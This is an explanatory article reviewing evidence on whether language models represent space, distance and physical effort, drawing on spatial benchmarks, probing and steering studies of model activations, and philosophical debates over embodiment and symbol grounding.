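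People got 71.3% of a sample of the questions right. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, got 45% right when it saw 32 frames from each video. For a ten-minute walk, that is one frame about every 19 seconds, so the model could easily miss a turn. With many more frames, GPT-5's score rose to 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at about 38%. People watched the full video, so missing frames explain part of the gap but not all of it. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

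GPT-5 did much worse than people at judging straight-line distance and choosing the right map of the walk. But GPT-5 and one other model were better at noticing when the walker had returned to an earlier place, which people often missed. The models' written reasoning suggests that they compared frames until they found a match. Matching frames can show that the walker was in the same place twice, but not the route taken in between.

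Mahendran and colleagues argue that the models rely on recognising places and reading street signs instead of tracking the walker's path. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right map 28.6% of the time when the maps had street names and 18.4% of the time, no better than guessing, when they did not. This is good evidence that the names helped Gemini. All the models answered both kinds of map question, but the researchers report scores only for Gemini on the follow-up tests, which supplied extra information such as written directions.

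The team also gave Gemini the camera's position and orientation, as a rough substitute for the signals people get from their bodies while walking. This barely improved its choice of map. Stronger models may use such information better. In ActSpace-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10.4 points higher with a complete route and a record of its movements than with only the essential photographs in random order. The complete route also contained extra views, so the movement record may account for only part of the gain.

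### Seeing from another position

Models make viewpoint errors even when they have the right measurements. For one type of question in CRISP, a model must imagine standing at one object and facing a second, then say where a third lies. The 13 models scored between 17% and 38%. Li and Yu then gave eight of them a correct written description of the scene, including the objects' sizes, distances, and directions such as "left" and "behind". Scores for distance in metres rose to between 98% and 100%, mostly because the models could now read the answer from the description. Scores for the imagined viewpoint were only 22% to 42%.

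Some of those viewpoint questions were hard to answer from the description because words such as "left" are too coarse to fix an exact position. A rule-based program that Li and Yu wrote to solve the questions also failed on some of them. But GPT-5-Mini made a clearer mistake on simple direction questions, where its score fell from 75.9% to 48.8% when it received the correct description. Li and Yu suspect that it interpreted "in front of" from the object's position when the description meant the camera's.

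ActSpace-Bench checks for this confusion with paired questions. If someone standing at the lamp and facing the sofa has the table on their left, they must have it on their right when standing at the sofa and facing the lamp. While exploring, the commercial models gave incompatible answers to 10% to 37% of these pairs. On the ideal route, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 26% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The best models can therefore usually change viewpoint when they have the evidence.

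When weaker commercial models got a direction wrong, they often erred on only one axis, for example answering front left instead of front right. On the ideal route, this was true of 83% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's direction errors and 91% of GPT-6 Luna's. The models had roughly located the object but described it from the wrong orientation. Many of the smaller models had a more basic problem, since they did little better than guessing even with all the evidence.

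### Which errors could a text-only model share?

GPT-6 Astra had trouble judging distances from images of simulated rooms. A text-only model has no images to misread, but it may not know where things are, as with the streets of West Lafayette. Giving it the positions solves that problem, and GPT-5.1's results with coordinates suggest that a strong model can then do the geometry.

A text-only model can misjudge scale when the distance isn't stated. If a user writes that the printer is at the other end of the office, the model has to estimate the distance from what it has read about offices. Even when the distance is stated, the model may misjudge what it means for a person, as some models did when choosing between walking and driving.

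A model can confuse viewpoints without seeing a picture. The walker's two right turns are enough to cause the confusion, and GPT-5-Mini appears to have made its mistake while reading a written description. Models can also lose track of a layout when they can no longer consult the evidence for it. In ActSpace-Bench, models kept only the first photograph and the eight most recent ones. GPT-6.1 Terra could locate 91.4% of the objects it had seen in photographs it still had, but only 14.6% of those in photographs it no longer had. A text-only model could have the same problem in a long conversation if the early directions are no longer available to it.

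These errors differ in how much they affect advice about effort. A model that estimates a 200-metre walk at 190 metres will almost certainly still recommend walking. A model that reverses a turn could send someone with a heavy suitcase 200 metres in the wrong direction, and they would have to carry it back.

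## Do models hold distance and effort internally?

A model that gives wrong directions may lack information about the layout or fail to use the information it has, and its answers alone seldom show which. Some researchers therefore look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of several thousand numbers. If the numbers for "Paris" contain the city's location, a simple calculation should recover it.

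### How a probe works

That calculation is called a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes on Llama-2, a family of text-trained models that is now several generations old. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. They ran each name through the model and recorded the activations at its last token. They then looked for weights that would turn those activations into a latitude:

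estimated latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations in one layer (8,192 of them in the largest model), and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The fitting procedure chooses weights that keep the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorising. Longitude has its own set of weights. Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on places they had left out of the fitting.

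They scored it with R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from guessing the average location every time:

R² = 1 − (probe's squared errors) / (squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For the largest model, the probe scored 0.91 on places around the world, 0.86 on places in the United States and 0.36 on places in New York City. The model therefore held much less information about locations within a city, which fits newer models' poor scores on the streets of West Lafayette. A similar probe scored 0.84 on the years in which historical figures died.

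A high score shows that the information is present and easy to read. It matters that a weighted sum can read it, because a powerful enough predictor might work out much of the answer itself. Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether a more powerful predictor would do better by replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network. The network scored 0.93 on the world's places, hardly better than the sum.

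Even a probe that only computes a weighted sum can supply geography that the model lacks. If the activations record only which country a place is in, the probe could learn a latitude for each country during fitting and put every French town in the middle of France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the fitting. They measured the error for each town as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the town's true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give 50%. The error rose from 7% to 16% when the town's country was left out. In New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 26% to 43%, which is close to random.

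The probe generally put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They add that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

### Putting words on a scale

An older method avoids fitting altogether. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, used word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that a program derives from which words occur near one another. To put animals on a scale of size, they subtracted the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" and compared the result with each animal's vector:

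size score of horse = v(horse) · [v(large) − v(small)]

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The word vectors in this study had 300 numbers each, but this invented example uses two. If "large" is (4, 2) and "small" is (1, 0), the difference is (3, 2). "Horse" at (3, 2) then scores 3×3 + 2×2 = 13, and "mouse" at (1, 1) scores 5. Grand and colleagues averaged nine such differences, including some from words like "huge" and "tiny", so that the scale didn't depend on one pair.

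*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022) compared scores from semantic projection with people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and danger. The median correlation was 0.47, and the method put two items in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names and gender to −0.15 for cities and cost.

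The researchers chose only the words at the ends of each scale, so the method had no chance to learn people's ratings. Its successes are therefore good evidence that patterns of word use carry some physical information. But the scores only place objects along a line. They don't give a horse's weight in kilograms or show how much harder a horse is to push than a dog.

### Does the model use the information?

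A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from models that process strings of brackets. Probes could read depth and distance within the string from the activations, but removing this information had little effect on the model's accuracy. In contrast, blocking the model's attention to the bracket it needed to match cut accuracy on long-distance matches by about 97 percentage points.

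Researchers test whether a model uses a quantity by changing its activations and seeing how the output changes. They can remove a pattern, strengthen it (steering), or copy in activations from a different input (patching). Gurnee and Tegmark did this with single neurons, the individual units that make up a layer. When they forced one time-sensitive neuron to different values, Llama-2 changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out. When they switched off two location-sensitive neurons, the model got worse at predicting certain words in Wikipedia articles. The most affected words included the climate type of a tropical town and "Europe" after "one of the oldest cities in".

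These experiments show that the model uses location to predict facts about regions, but not that it works out how far apart two towns are, which would mean combining two locations. A person could calculate the distance from the probe's estimates, but that wouldn't show that the model does.

A newer study, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), intervened more directly on spatial reasoning while models followed written instructions that moved something through space. Copying in activations from a different position, mostly in the middle layers, shifted the answers toward the path that would follow from that position. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on this task and by 29% on questions about orientation, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

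*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect for descriptions of how objects are laid out. Steering along the probe's directions raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer, again mostly in the middle layers. The probes also worked on more natural sentences and in several languages, so they did not depend only on the wording of the original examples.

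This is good evidence that models use internal information about position and direction, but the evidence on numbers with units is less clear. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found directions in the activations that track quantities such as a person's year of birth, and shifting the activations along them changed the models' answers. These shifts also had large side effects on other quantities, which suggests that some of the directions encode "a larger number" in general. A direction that appeared to encode distance in kilometres would need to be tested for the same side effects.

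### A street map of Manhattan

Another test for an internal map is whether a model's routes are consistent with one another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each route gave the start, the destination and a list of moves such as "N" and "SW", and the models were not given a map. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on slightly varied shortest routes and one on random wandering.

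All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, meaning a street led that way. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained model.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal moves are weak evidence that it has an internal map. Their example is Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will nearly always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full.

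The team therefore used a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any way of continuing one should also be possible for the other. On this test, the random-wandering model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. The map the team reconstructed from the random-wandering model's routes contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so random errors alone don't explain the model's flawed one.

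Detours also caused failures. When the team replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Detours affected the random-wandering model much less. Its share fell to 51% only when the team replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-wandering model and reached a different conclusion. They found a distinct pattern of activations for nearly every intersection. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next move led from the new intersection toward the destination. When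 they used patterns for random intersections instead, this happened 8% of the time. A separate pattern indicated the direction of the destination, and removing it left the moves legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map but produces bad routes when it loses track of its position. The activation patterns for its 4,516 intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong one can override it. This happens mostly on trips unlike those in training. In the map-drawing test, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. The researchers also examined 94 pairs of routes that failed the continuation test, and in every pair the activations placed both routes at the same, correct intersection.

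Teleportation is strong evidence that this model has a map and uses it. But losing track of its position explains some of its failures better than others. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of long trips with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. The success rate with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, and the continuation score from 0.52 to 0.69. The reinforcement may not have fully fixed the problem, but the model may also have other weaknesses.

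The reply also doesn't show that the models trained on shorter routes have a reliable map. With Beckmann and colleagues' method, 99.6% of intersections could be reliably identified from the activations of the random-wandering model, but only 13% to 17% from those of the other two. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise found that, in their small grids, training on wandering produced a map-like representation but training on shortest paths did not. Model design matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers.

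The taxi map mostly records which intersections connect. A simple formula could also recover latitude and longitude almost perfectly from its patterns, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model uses those coordinates. A model can follow streets to a destination without any measure of their length.

The taxi models also learned only from routes, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. But Vafa and colleagues tried their continuation test on language models too, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave the full arrangement, but scored only 0.21 when it had to treat two equivalent sets of clues alike. No one examined GPT-4's internals to find out why, and it is now an old model.

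### Orbits and the law of gravity

A map records where things are. Predicting what will happen to them in a new situation takes something more like a physical law. In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

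F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the model had learned the law of gravitation, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. A model that had already learned the law should need few examples. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. One formula, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), leaves out distance. They concluded that the model had learned separate rules of thumb.

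Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the extra training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment and also applied a linear probe to the original, unmodified model. The probe's estimates of force correlated with the true values at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the retrained model and 0.45 for a probe that saw only the raw inputs. Retraining made speed and distance from the sun harder to read from the activations, but not mass.

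Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the original model's failure to the way it received positions. Its input format split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, without indicating that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. The model learned the spatial layout only roughly, so it could not work out accurate distances or forces.

Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make them more stable. When a model received only a planet's last two positions, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it received 100 positions, the probe recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the force less well (R² of about 0.9). The models that received 100 positions made better long-range predictions. They could continue the ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did before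 Newton explained why orbits are elliptical.

The replies weaken the claim that the original model had learned nothing about force. But neither team tested whether changing the force signal changed the predicted orbit, so the replies show that the model contained the information but not that it used it. Vafa and colleagues also asked the practical question of whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. If retraining erases the useful information, that model still can't do so with that method.

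### Effort, weight and difficulty

The evidence on distance is much stronger than the evidence on bodily effort. Grand and colleagues' 17 features included weight, which is only one part of effort, but not effort itself.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) identified features in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, whose activity correlated with how strongly people associate a word with the senses or with movement. Steering the movement feature while the model listed properties of concepts increased sensory and bodily properties by 4.7%, compared with a 14.7% increase in social properties from steering a social feature. The features also responded to some unrelated words. The results are weak evidence that the model represents effort, because even a feature that responded only to movement words could respond to "lift" in the same way whether the object was a pen or a sofa.

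Researchers have studied mental difficulty in more detail. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a direction in the activations that tracks how hard people find a problem. Steering a small mathematics model toward "easier" made its answers shorter and more accurate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that models encode difficulty for people separately from difficulty for themselves. On competition mathematics, estimates from probes of the activations correlated with difficulty for people at 0.83 to 0.87 and with difficulty for the model at 0.40 to 0.64.

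"Effort" in research on language models often means the amount of reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the length of two models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. Tasks that took people longer also drew longer reasoning, with a correlation of about 0.89 across tasks. The study did not measure physical effort, but the result suggests that a model can represent how hard a task is for people separately from how hard it is for the model. It would have to do this to represent physical effort, since it expends none when a person carries a sofa.

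In the car wash experiments, the longer the distance, the less models favoured walking, but they could do this by representing distance alone. A probe for effort would need actions that differ in effort but not in distance. Because stairs take more energy than level ground, researchers could describe staircases and corridors of equal length and fit a probe to the energy each takes. They would have to test it on other actions, such as carrying shopping or pushing a pram, to make sure it wasn't just detecting the word "stairs". If steering then changed a model's advice about taking the stairs but not its estimate of their length, the model would be using something closer to effort than to distance.

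## Does representing physical cost require a body?

A language model has no body, so whatever it represents about physical effort comes from data about people's bodies. Several philosophers and psychologists argue that such data can never be enough to represent effort. Their arguments are much stronger about what effort feels like than about predicting how it changes with distance, load or slope. Advice about moving a sofa depends mostly on those predictions.

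### Feeling effort and predicting it

Someone who drags a suitcase upstairs feels the strain in their arms and runs short of breath. A system without a body may never know what that is like, however much it reads. Predicting the cost of the climb is a separate task, because it only requires estimating one quantity from others. For example, the least work needed to raise a person of mass m and a load of mass L through a height h is

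W = (m + L) × g × h

where g is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 newtons per kilogram. A 70-kilogram person does about 2,060 joules of work against gravity on a three-metre flight of stairs. A 20-kilogram suitcase raises this to about 2,650 joules, or 29% more.

The formula is incomplete. Muscles lose most of the energy they use as heat, and carrying a suitcase is tiring even along a flat corridor, where h, the height gained, is zero. A better formula would need measurements of people walking and carrying things, but once researchers have those, a pocket calculator can apply the formula even though it has no body.

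In Summerside and Ahmed's reaching experiment, the subjective value of effort tracked the energy people used. A system that predicted the energy accurately could therefore also predict much of how people would weigh the effort, without feeling any of it.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad discusses both ability and feeling in *What would “feel” mean to a Zombie?* (2023), a conversation with GPT-4. He points out that the model can write "apple" but can't see an apple, point one out or handle it. A robot might have those abilities. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. If such a being is possible, it could carry a sofa and correctly warn that the stairs would be harder than the corridor, without ever feeling tired.

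### Symbols and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, instead of only for the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols that the learner can't read. The argument assumes that symbols can't become connected to the world through other unconnected symbols, and that a text-trained model has only symbols. If so, when such a model writes "heavy", the word refers to weight only for the reader.

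Harnad's own account allows for some learning from language, though. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description, so a system doesn't need direct experience of everything it has words for. Most leading models have been trained on many pictures of horses and stripes. Pictures may help less with learning "heavy", because weight isn't visible. But ordinary text contains far more than a dictionary does, including how much sofas weigh and how many people carried them. A system could learn from this how weight relates to the need for help, even if its word "kilogram" isn't connected to any experience of lifting.

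Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To learn meaning, a system has to learn this relation.
2. A system trained only on form, such as written text, never receives the other half of the relation.
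3. Such a system therefore can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict how one of them replies to the other, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the remaining speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for improvements, it can only send the kind of praise that earlier messages contained. They argue that the octopus would fail when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, because it can't connect the words to real objects. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar request.

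The story supports the conclusion that the octopus doesn't know what "stick" refers to. It also supports a practical prediction that a system trained only on form will eventually fail to help, revealing that it doesn't understand. GPT-3's unworkable plans for the gumballs fit this prediction, but some later results don't. DeepSeek R1, which takes only text, did almost as well as people on Li and colleagues' paired questions, such as whether to carry a couch or a lamp. A text-trained model can therefore come close to people in judging when a load is too heavy, at least when choosing between two actions.

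The octopus also had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model's training text includes survival guides, removal companies' advice and accounts of bear attacks. The amount of text matters to Bender and Koller's practical prediction that the octopus couldn't help someone facing a bear, though not to their argument about reference.

They also imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without running any of them. A program's meaning is the output it produces for each input, which the model never observes. But programmers often write comments and tests that state what a program should return, so form can contain more information about meaning than it seems to. Likewise, when people write "we had to put the sofa down on every landing", the sentence is only form, but it reports the result of a physical event.

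Bender and Koller use the term "language model" only for systems trained to predict strings of text, so their second premise does not cover most of the leading models of 2026, which also train on images. A defender could extend the argument by saying that pictures don't show effort either, but researchers can test that claim because it is about missing information.

### Having something at stake

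The philosopher Anthony Chemero argues in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (2023) that a science of cognition has to focus on people as social animals with bodies. His reason, quoted in the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), is that people care about the world because they are committed to their own survival, whereas language models "don't give a damn".

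As an argument about understanding, this has two premises: things have meaning for people because people's survival depends on them, and nothing has this importance for a language model. The conclusion is that language models don't understand the world as people do. The argument is quite persuasive when applied to effort. A climb matters to a hiker because it uses limited energy and exhaustion can be dangerous, but a model loses nothing when it recommends one.

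A robot body would not be enough to meet this objection. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a robot controlled by a language model as a statistical model of human language attached to a body with no basic biological needs. Engineers could program the robot to save its battery, and energy would then count as a cost in its plans, but Chemero could reply that the robot still doesn't care whether the battery runs out.

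But the argument concerns whether models think as people do. It would show that models can't predict effort only if those who exert an effort were the only ones who could estimate it, which is false. A removal company's office can quote for a job that others will do, and an insurer can estimate the risk of a sport that none of its staff play.

*Large Models of What?* (2024) compares language models to aircraft, whose designers have different aims from zoologists and achieve flight by different means from animals. The paper uses this comparison as part of its argument that producing text differs from human language. But aircraft do fly, so the analogy also suggests that a model might predict effort accurately by means that no animal uses.

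Facing the consequences of a mistake could still help a system learn. Someone who walks to the car wash without the car has to walk back for it and will probably not do it again. A model that recommends walking faces no such consequence, so its developers have to supply the correction during training. A body is therefore convenient for this kind of learning but not necessary.

### The case that language is enough

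The opposing case starts from the fact that people's descriptions depend on the world. People write about stopping for breath on stairs more often than in corridors, and about asking friends to help move a sofa more often than a lamp. If these patterns preserve the relations between weight, height and effort, a system that models the patterns closely enough can recover those relations. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue more broadly that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use. Mahowald and colleagues take a similar view of commonsense knowledge.

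Evidence about the brain does not contradict this. Mahowald and colleagues describe people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language but may still be able to play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. This shows that people don't need language to use such knowledge, but it leaves open whether a learner could acquire the knowledge through language.

It is doubtful that patterns in text preserve enough information about physical effort. Reporting bias is a particular problem here because writers leave out how much effort things take when everyone already knows. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, the researcher Sean Trott points to abstract concepts, since people understand many ideas that don't seem to correspond to any sensation or movement. This example doesn't help much with effort, which is closely tied to the body. Trott also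 describes the case against grounding as more a loose collection of observations than a connected body of research.

People who are blind from birth provide a more direct test of learning without a sense. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with limited vision understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people did. The argument is that these people can't have learned about colour by seeing it, so they must have learned largely from what others say. Language can therefore make up for a missing sense, though imperfectly, as blind people's beliefs about animal colours show.

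The comparison with language models is also weaker than it appears, because blind people can touch, hear and move. Xu and colleagues note that knowledge from touch and internal sensations correlates with visual knowledge, so these senses may fill in some of what sight would provide. Blind people also climb stairs and carry shopping, so they know effort first-hand. A closer parallel would be someone who has never walked predicting how tiring a staircase is for other people, though even that person would know what it is like to strain some muscles.

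### Do chatbots already act?

Another reply is that deployed models are less cut off from the world than critics suppose. Simon McGregor, who asked in 2023 whether ChatGPT is really disembodied, is associated with this view. The argument is that the important thing about having a body is being able to act on the world and receive feedback, and that chatbots do this through their users, so they are embodied to some degree.

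A post from the Donders Institute, a Dutch centre for brain research, describes a delayed loop of this kind, in which people write prompts and act on the answers. For example, a user might follow a chatbot's advice to walk to the car wash, arrive without the car and come back to complain. If the developer trains the next model on that conversation, the failed trip changes that model.

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this loop includes no physical sensors or motors. ChatGPT cannot sense changes in its physical surroundings, or alter those surroundings and so change what it senses next. In the car wash example, the user does the walking and the model receives a sentence about it. That sentence has the same gaps as other text, because the user is unlikely to report that a short, flat walk was easy.

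The argument is therefore weak evidence that chatbots have bodies in the sense that matters for effort. But if feedback from users made a model's predictions about effort accurate, that would show that reports from people with bodies are enough for a model to represent effort, a claim that critics such as Bender and Koller reject.

### Comparing models with people on 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues tested how well models without bodies represent bodily experience. They used existing ratings of English words on several scales, from 829 people in one project and 3,500 in another. Seven scales measured qualities with no direct connection to the senses, such as how good or bad, how exciting and how big a thing is. Six measured how much people experience a concept through a particular sense. Five motor scales measured how much people experience it through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, head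 or torso.

The team gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also trained on images. They ran each model four times in 2023 or soon after and compared its ratings with people's. All four models are now several generations old. At first, the models answered the sensory and motor questions by saying they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each concept. The models therefore had to predict people's experience, which suits the question of whether a model can represent effort without feeling it.

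The main analysis used the agreement between two people as a benchmark. Each comparison tested one model on one scale, and the model met the benchmark if its ratings were statistically no further from a person's than another person's were. Models met it in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses, four of 24 on sensory scales and two of 20 on movement scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six sensory and movement successes.

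An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations between the models' average ratings and people's, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking:

| | GPT-3.5, text only | GPT-4, text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

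Xu and colleagues also compared how the ratings grouped words, such as whether "pasta" came out closer to "noodles" than to "roses". OpenAI's two models were about 0.21 less similar to people for movement than for the scales unrelated to the senses, but only about 0.02 less similar for the senses. Google's models were more than 0.2 less similar for both movement and the senses. The study's summary describes a moderate gap for the senses and a larger one for movement. On this measure, that pattern fits OpenAI's models better than Google's.

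Most surprisingly, GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience concepts through their hands and arms matched individual people's ratings more closely than those ratings matched one another, and the same was true of touch. This benchmark is fairly lenient, because a model's rating may resemble an average of many people's views, and an average usually agrees with individuals better than they agree with each other. Still, GPT-4 had never touched anything, so a system can acquire some knowledge about using hands without having them.

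The wording of the questions may also have made the motor gap look larger. As a check, the team had GPT-4 rate words on grasping and compared its ratings with a separate set of human ratings. The correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the broader question about hands and arms. People's answers to these two questions correlated at only 0.55, so the questions measure different things. Knowing whether a hand can grasp an object is probably more useful for deciding whether someone can carry it than knowing how strongly people associate it with their arms.

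None of the scales measured effort. A model could learn that people experience both "stroll" and "climb" through their legs without learning that climbing is harder. The study is therefore good evidence that models in 2023 had a gap in their knowledge of bodily experience, but only indirect evidence about physical cost.

Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor motor results. People may write less about movement than about other things, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. They support the second explanation with evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. That evidence is about human brains, and a system with a different design might not need anything like a motor cortex. The first explanation would also account for the poor results, and if it is right, better data could improve them.

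### What images added

Xu and colleagues compared each image-trained model with a text-only model from the same company to see what images contributed. As they expected, images helped most on scales closely related to sight, such as how easy a concept is to imagine. The strength of a scale's relation to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Touch was among the scales related to sight, since people can see that a surface is rough. GPT-4 scored well on touch without any data from touching things.

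These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, because the companies changed other things between models and didn't disclose most of them. Xu and colleagues mention in passing that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4 on the ratings. They cite this as further evidence that models still struggle with sensory and motor features, but it also makes the role of images less certain, because DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model. Images may well have helped GPT-4, but better training on text can apparently produce similar scores.

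For *It takes a body to understand the world*, an article in The Conversation, Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones asked GPT-3 whether a paper sandwich wrapper or a hamburger bun would be better for covering one's hair at work. It chose the bun. People know how a wrapper feels, what it weighs and what they could do with it, and Glenberg and Jones argue that this understanding comes from having a body. But leading models, which also lack bodies, now do well on everyday questions like those in *Global PIQA*, so lacking a body is a poor explanation for most of GPT-3's mistakes on such questions.

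*From Text to Motion* (2023) tested knowledge of movement by connecting GPT-4 to Alter3, a humanoid robot. Without additional training, the system could perform various actions, including imitating ghosts and animals. The researchers concluded that the model contained extensive descriptions of movement. However, a gesture can look right whether or not it would tire a person, so the experiment shows little about effort.

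### Simulators and simulated action

Researchers have also tried to supply physical experience directly. *Mind's Eye*, a Google project from 2022, used a physics simulator to predict the outcome of the situation in a question, such as how two objects of different weights would move, and added the result to the model's prompt. Accuracy rose by about 28 percentage points on average when the prompt contained no worked examples. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the added information.

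In *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023), researchers trained language models on written records of a simulated agent carrying out tasks and exploring at random in a virtual home. The models got better at things like planning household activities and keeping track of objects. The paper calls this "embodied experience", but the models learned from text about what the agent had done, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of records of action than for the value of having a body.

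Newer results suggest the same thing. A small model got much better at *FlowBench* by training on pictures with correct answers, and the taxi model learned its map of Manhattan from written lists of turns.

In ActSpace-Bench, the most direct recent comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher when given the views along an ideal route than when they explored by controlling the camera themselves. The models had already finished training, so this result doesn't show whether exploring would help a model learn. They also had nothing to carry and couldn't get tired, so the test didn't involve physical effort.

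### A body or more information?

*Glamour muscles* (2023) questions whether embodiment makes any special contribution. Robots can do things that language models can't, but different machines have different uses whether or not they have bodies. Defenders of embodiment often reply that a robot can control what information it receives. It can push a box to find out whether the box is heavy, while a text-trained model has to rely on what people have written down.

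That advantage could be important because it would let a system collect the facts that people leave out of text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) makes the related point that people can settle a disagreement by checking the world. Its author, Murray Shanahan, adds that putting a language model in a robot such as SayCan doesn't give the model this kind of learning, since it had already learned language from text.

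A good experiment would separate the effect of controlling a robot from the effect of the information gained by doing so. Researchers could let one copy of a model direct a robot that carries loads along corridors and up ramps while sensors measure the energy it uses. They would train a second copy on a complete recording of the first one's actions and measurements, and a third on an equal amount of other data. If the first two predicted the energy needed for new loads and slopes equally well, and both beat the third, the information would explain the gain. If the first did better than the second, controlling the robot would have helped too.

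A body may make learning more efficient even if it isn't necessary. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. A child learns in an afternoon that stairs are tiring. This suggests that text is a slow way to learn about the physical world and that a robot might need much less data, but it doesn't set a limit on what a model can eventually learn from text.

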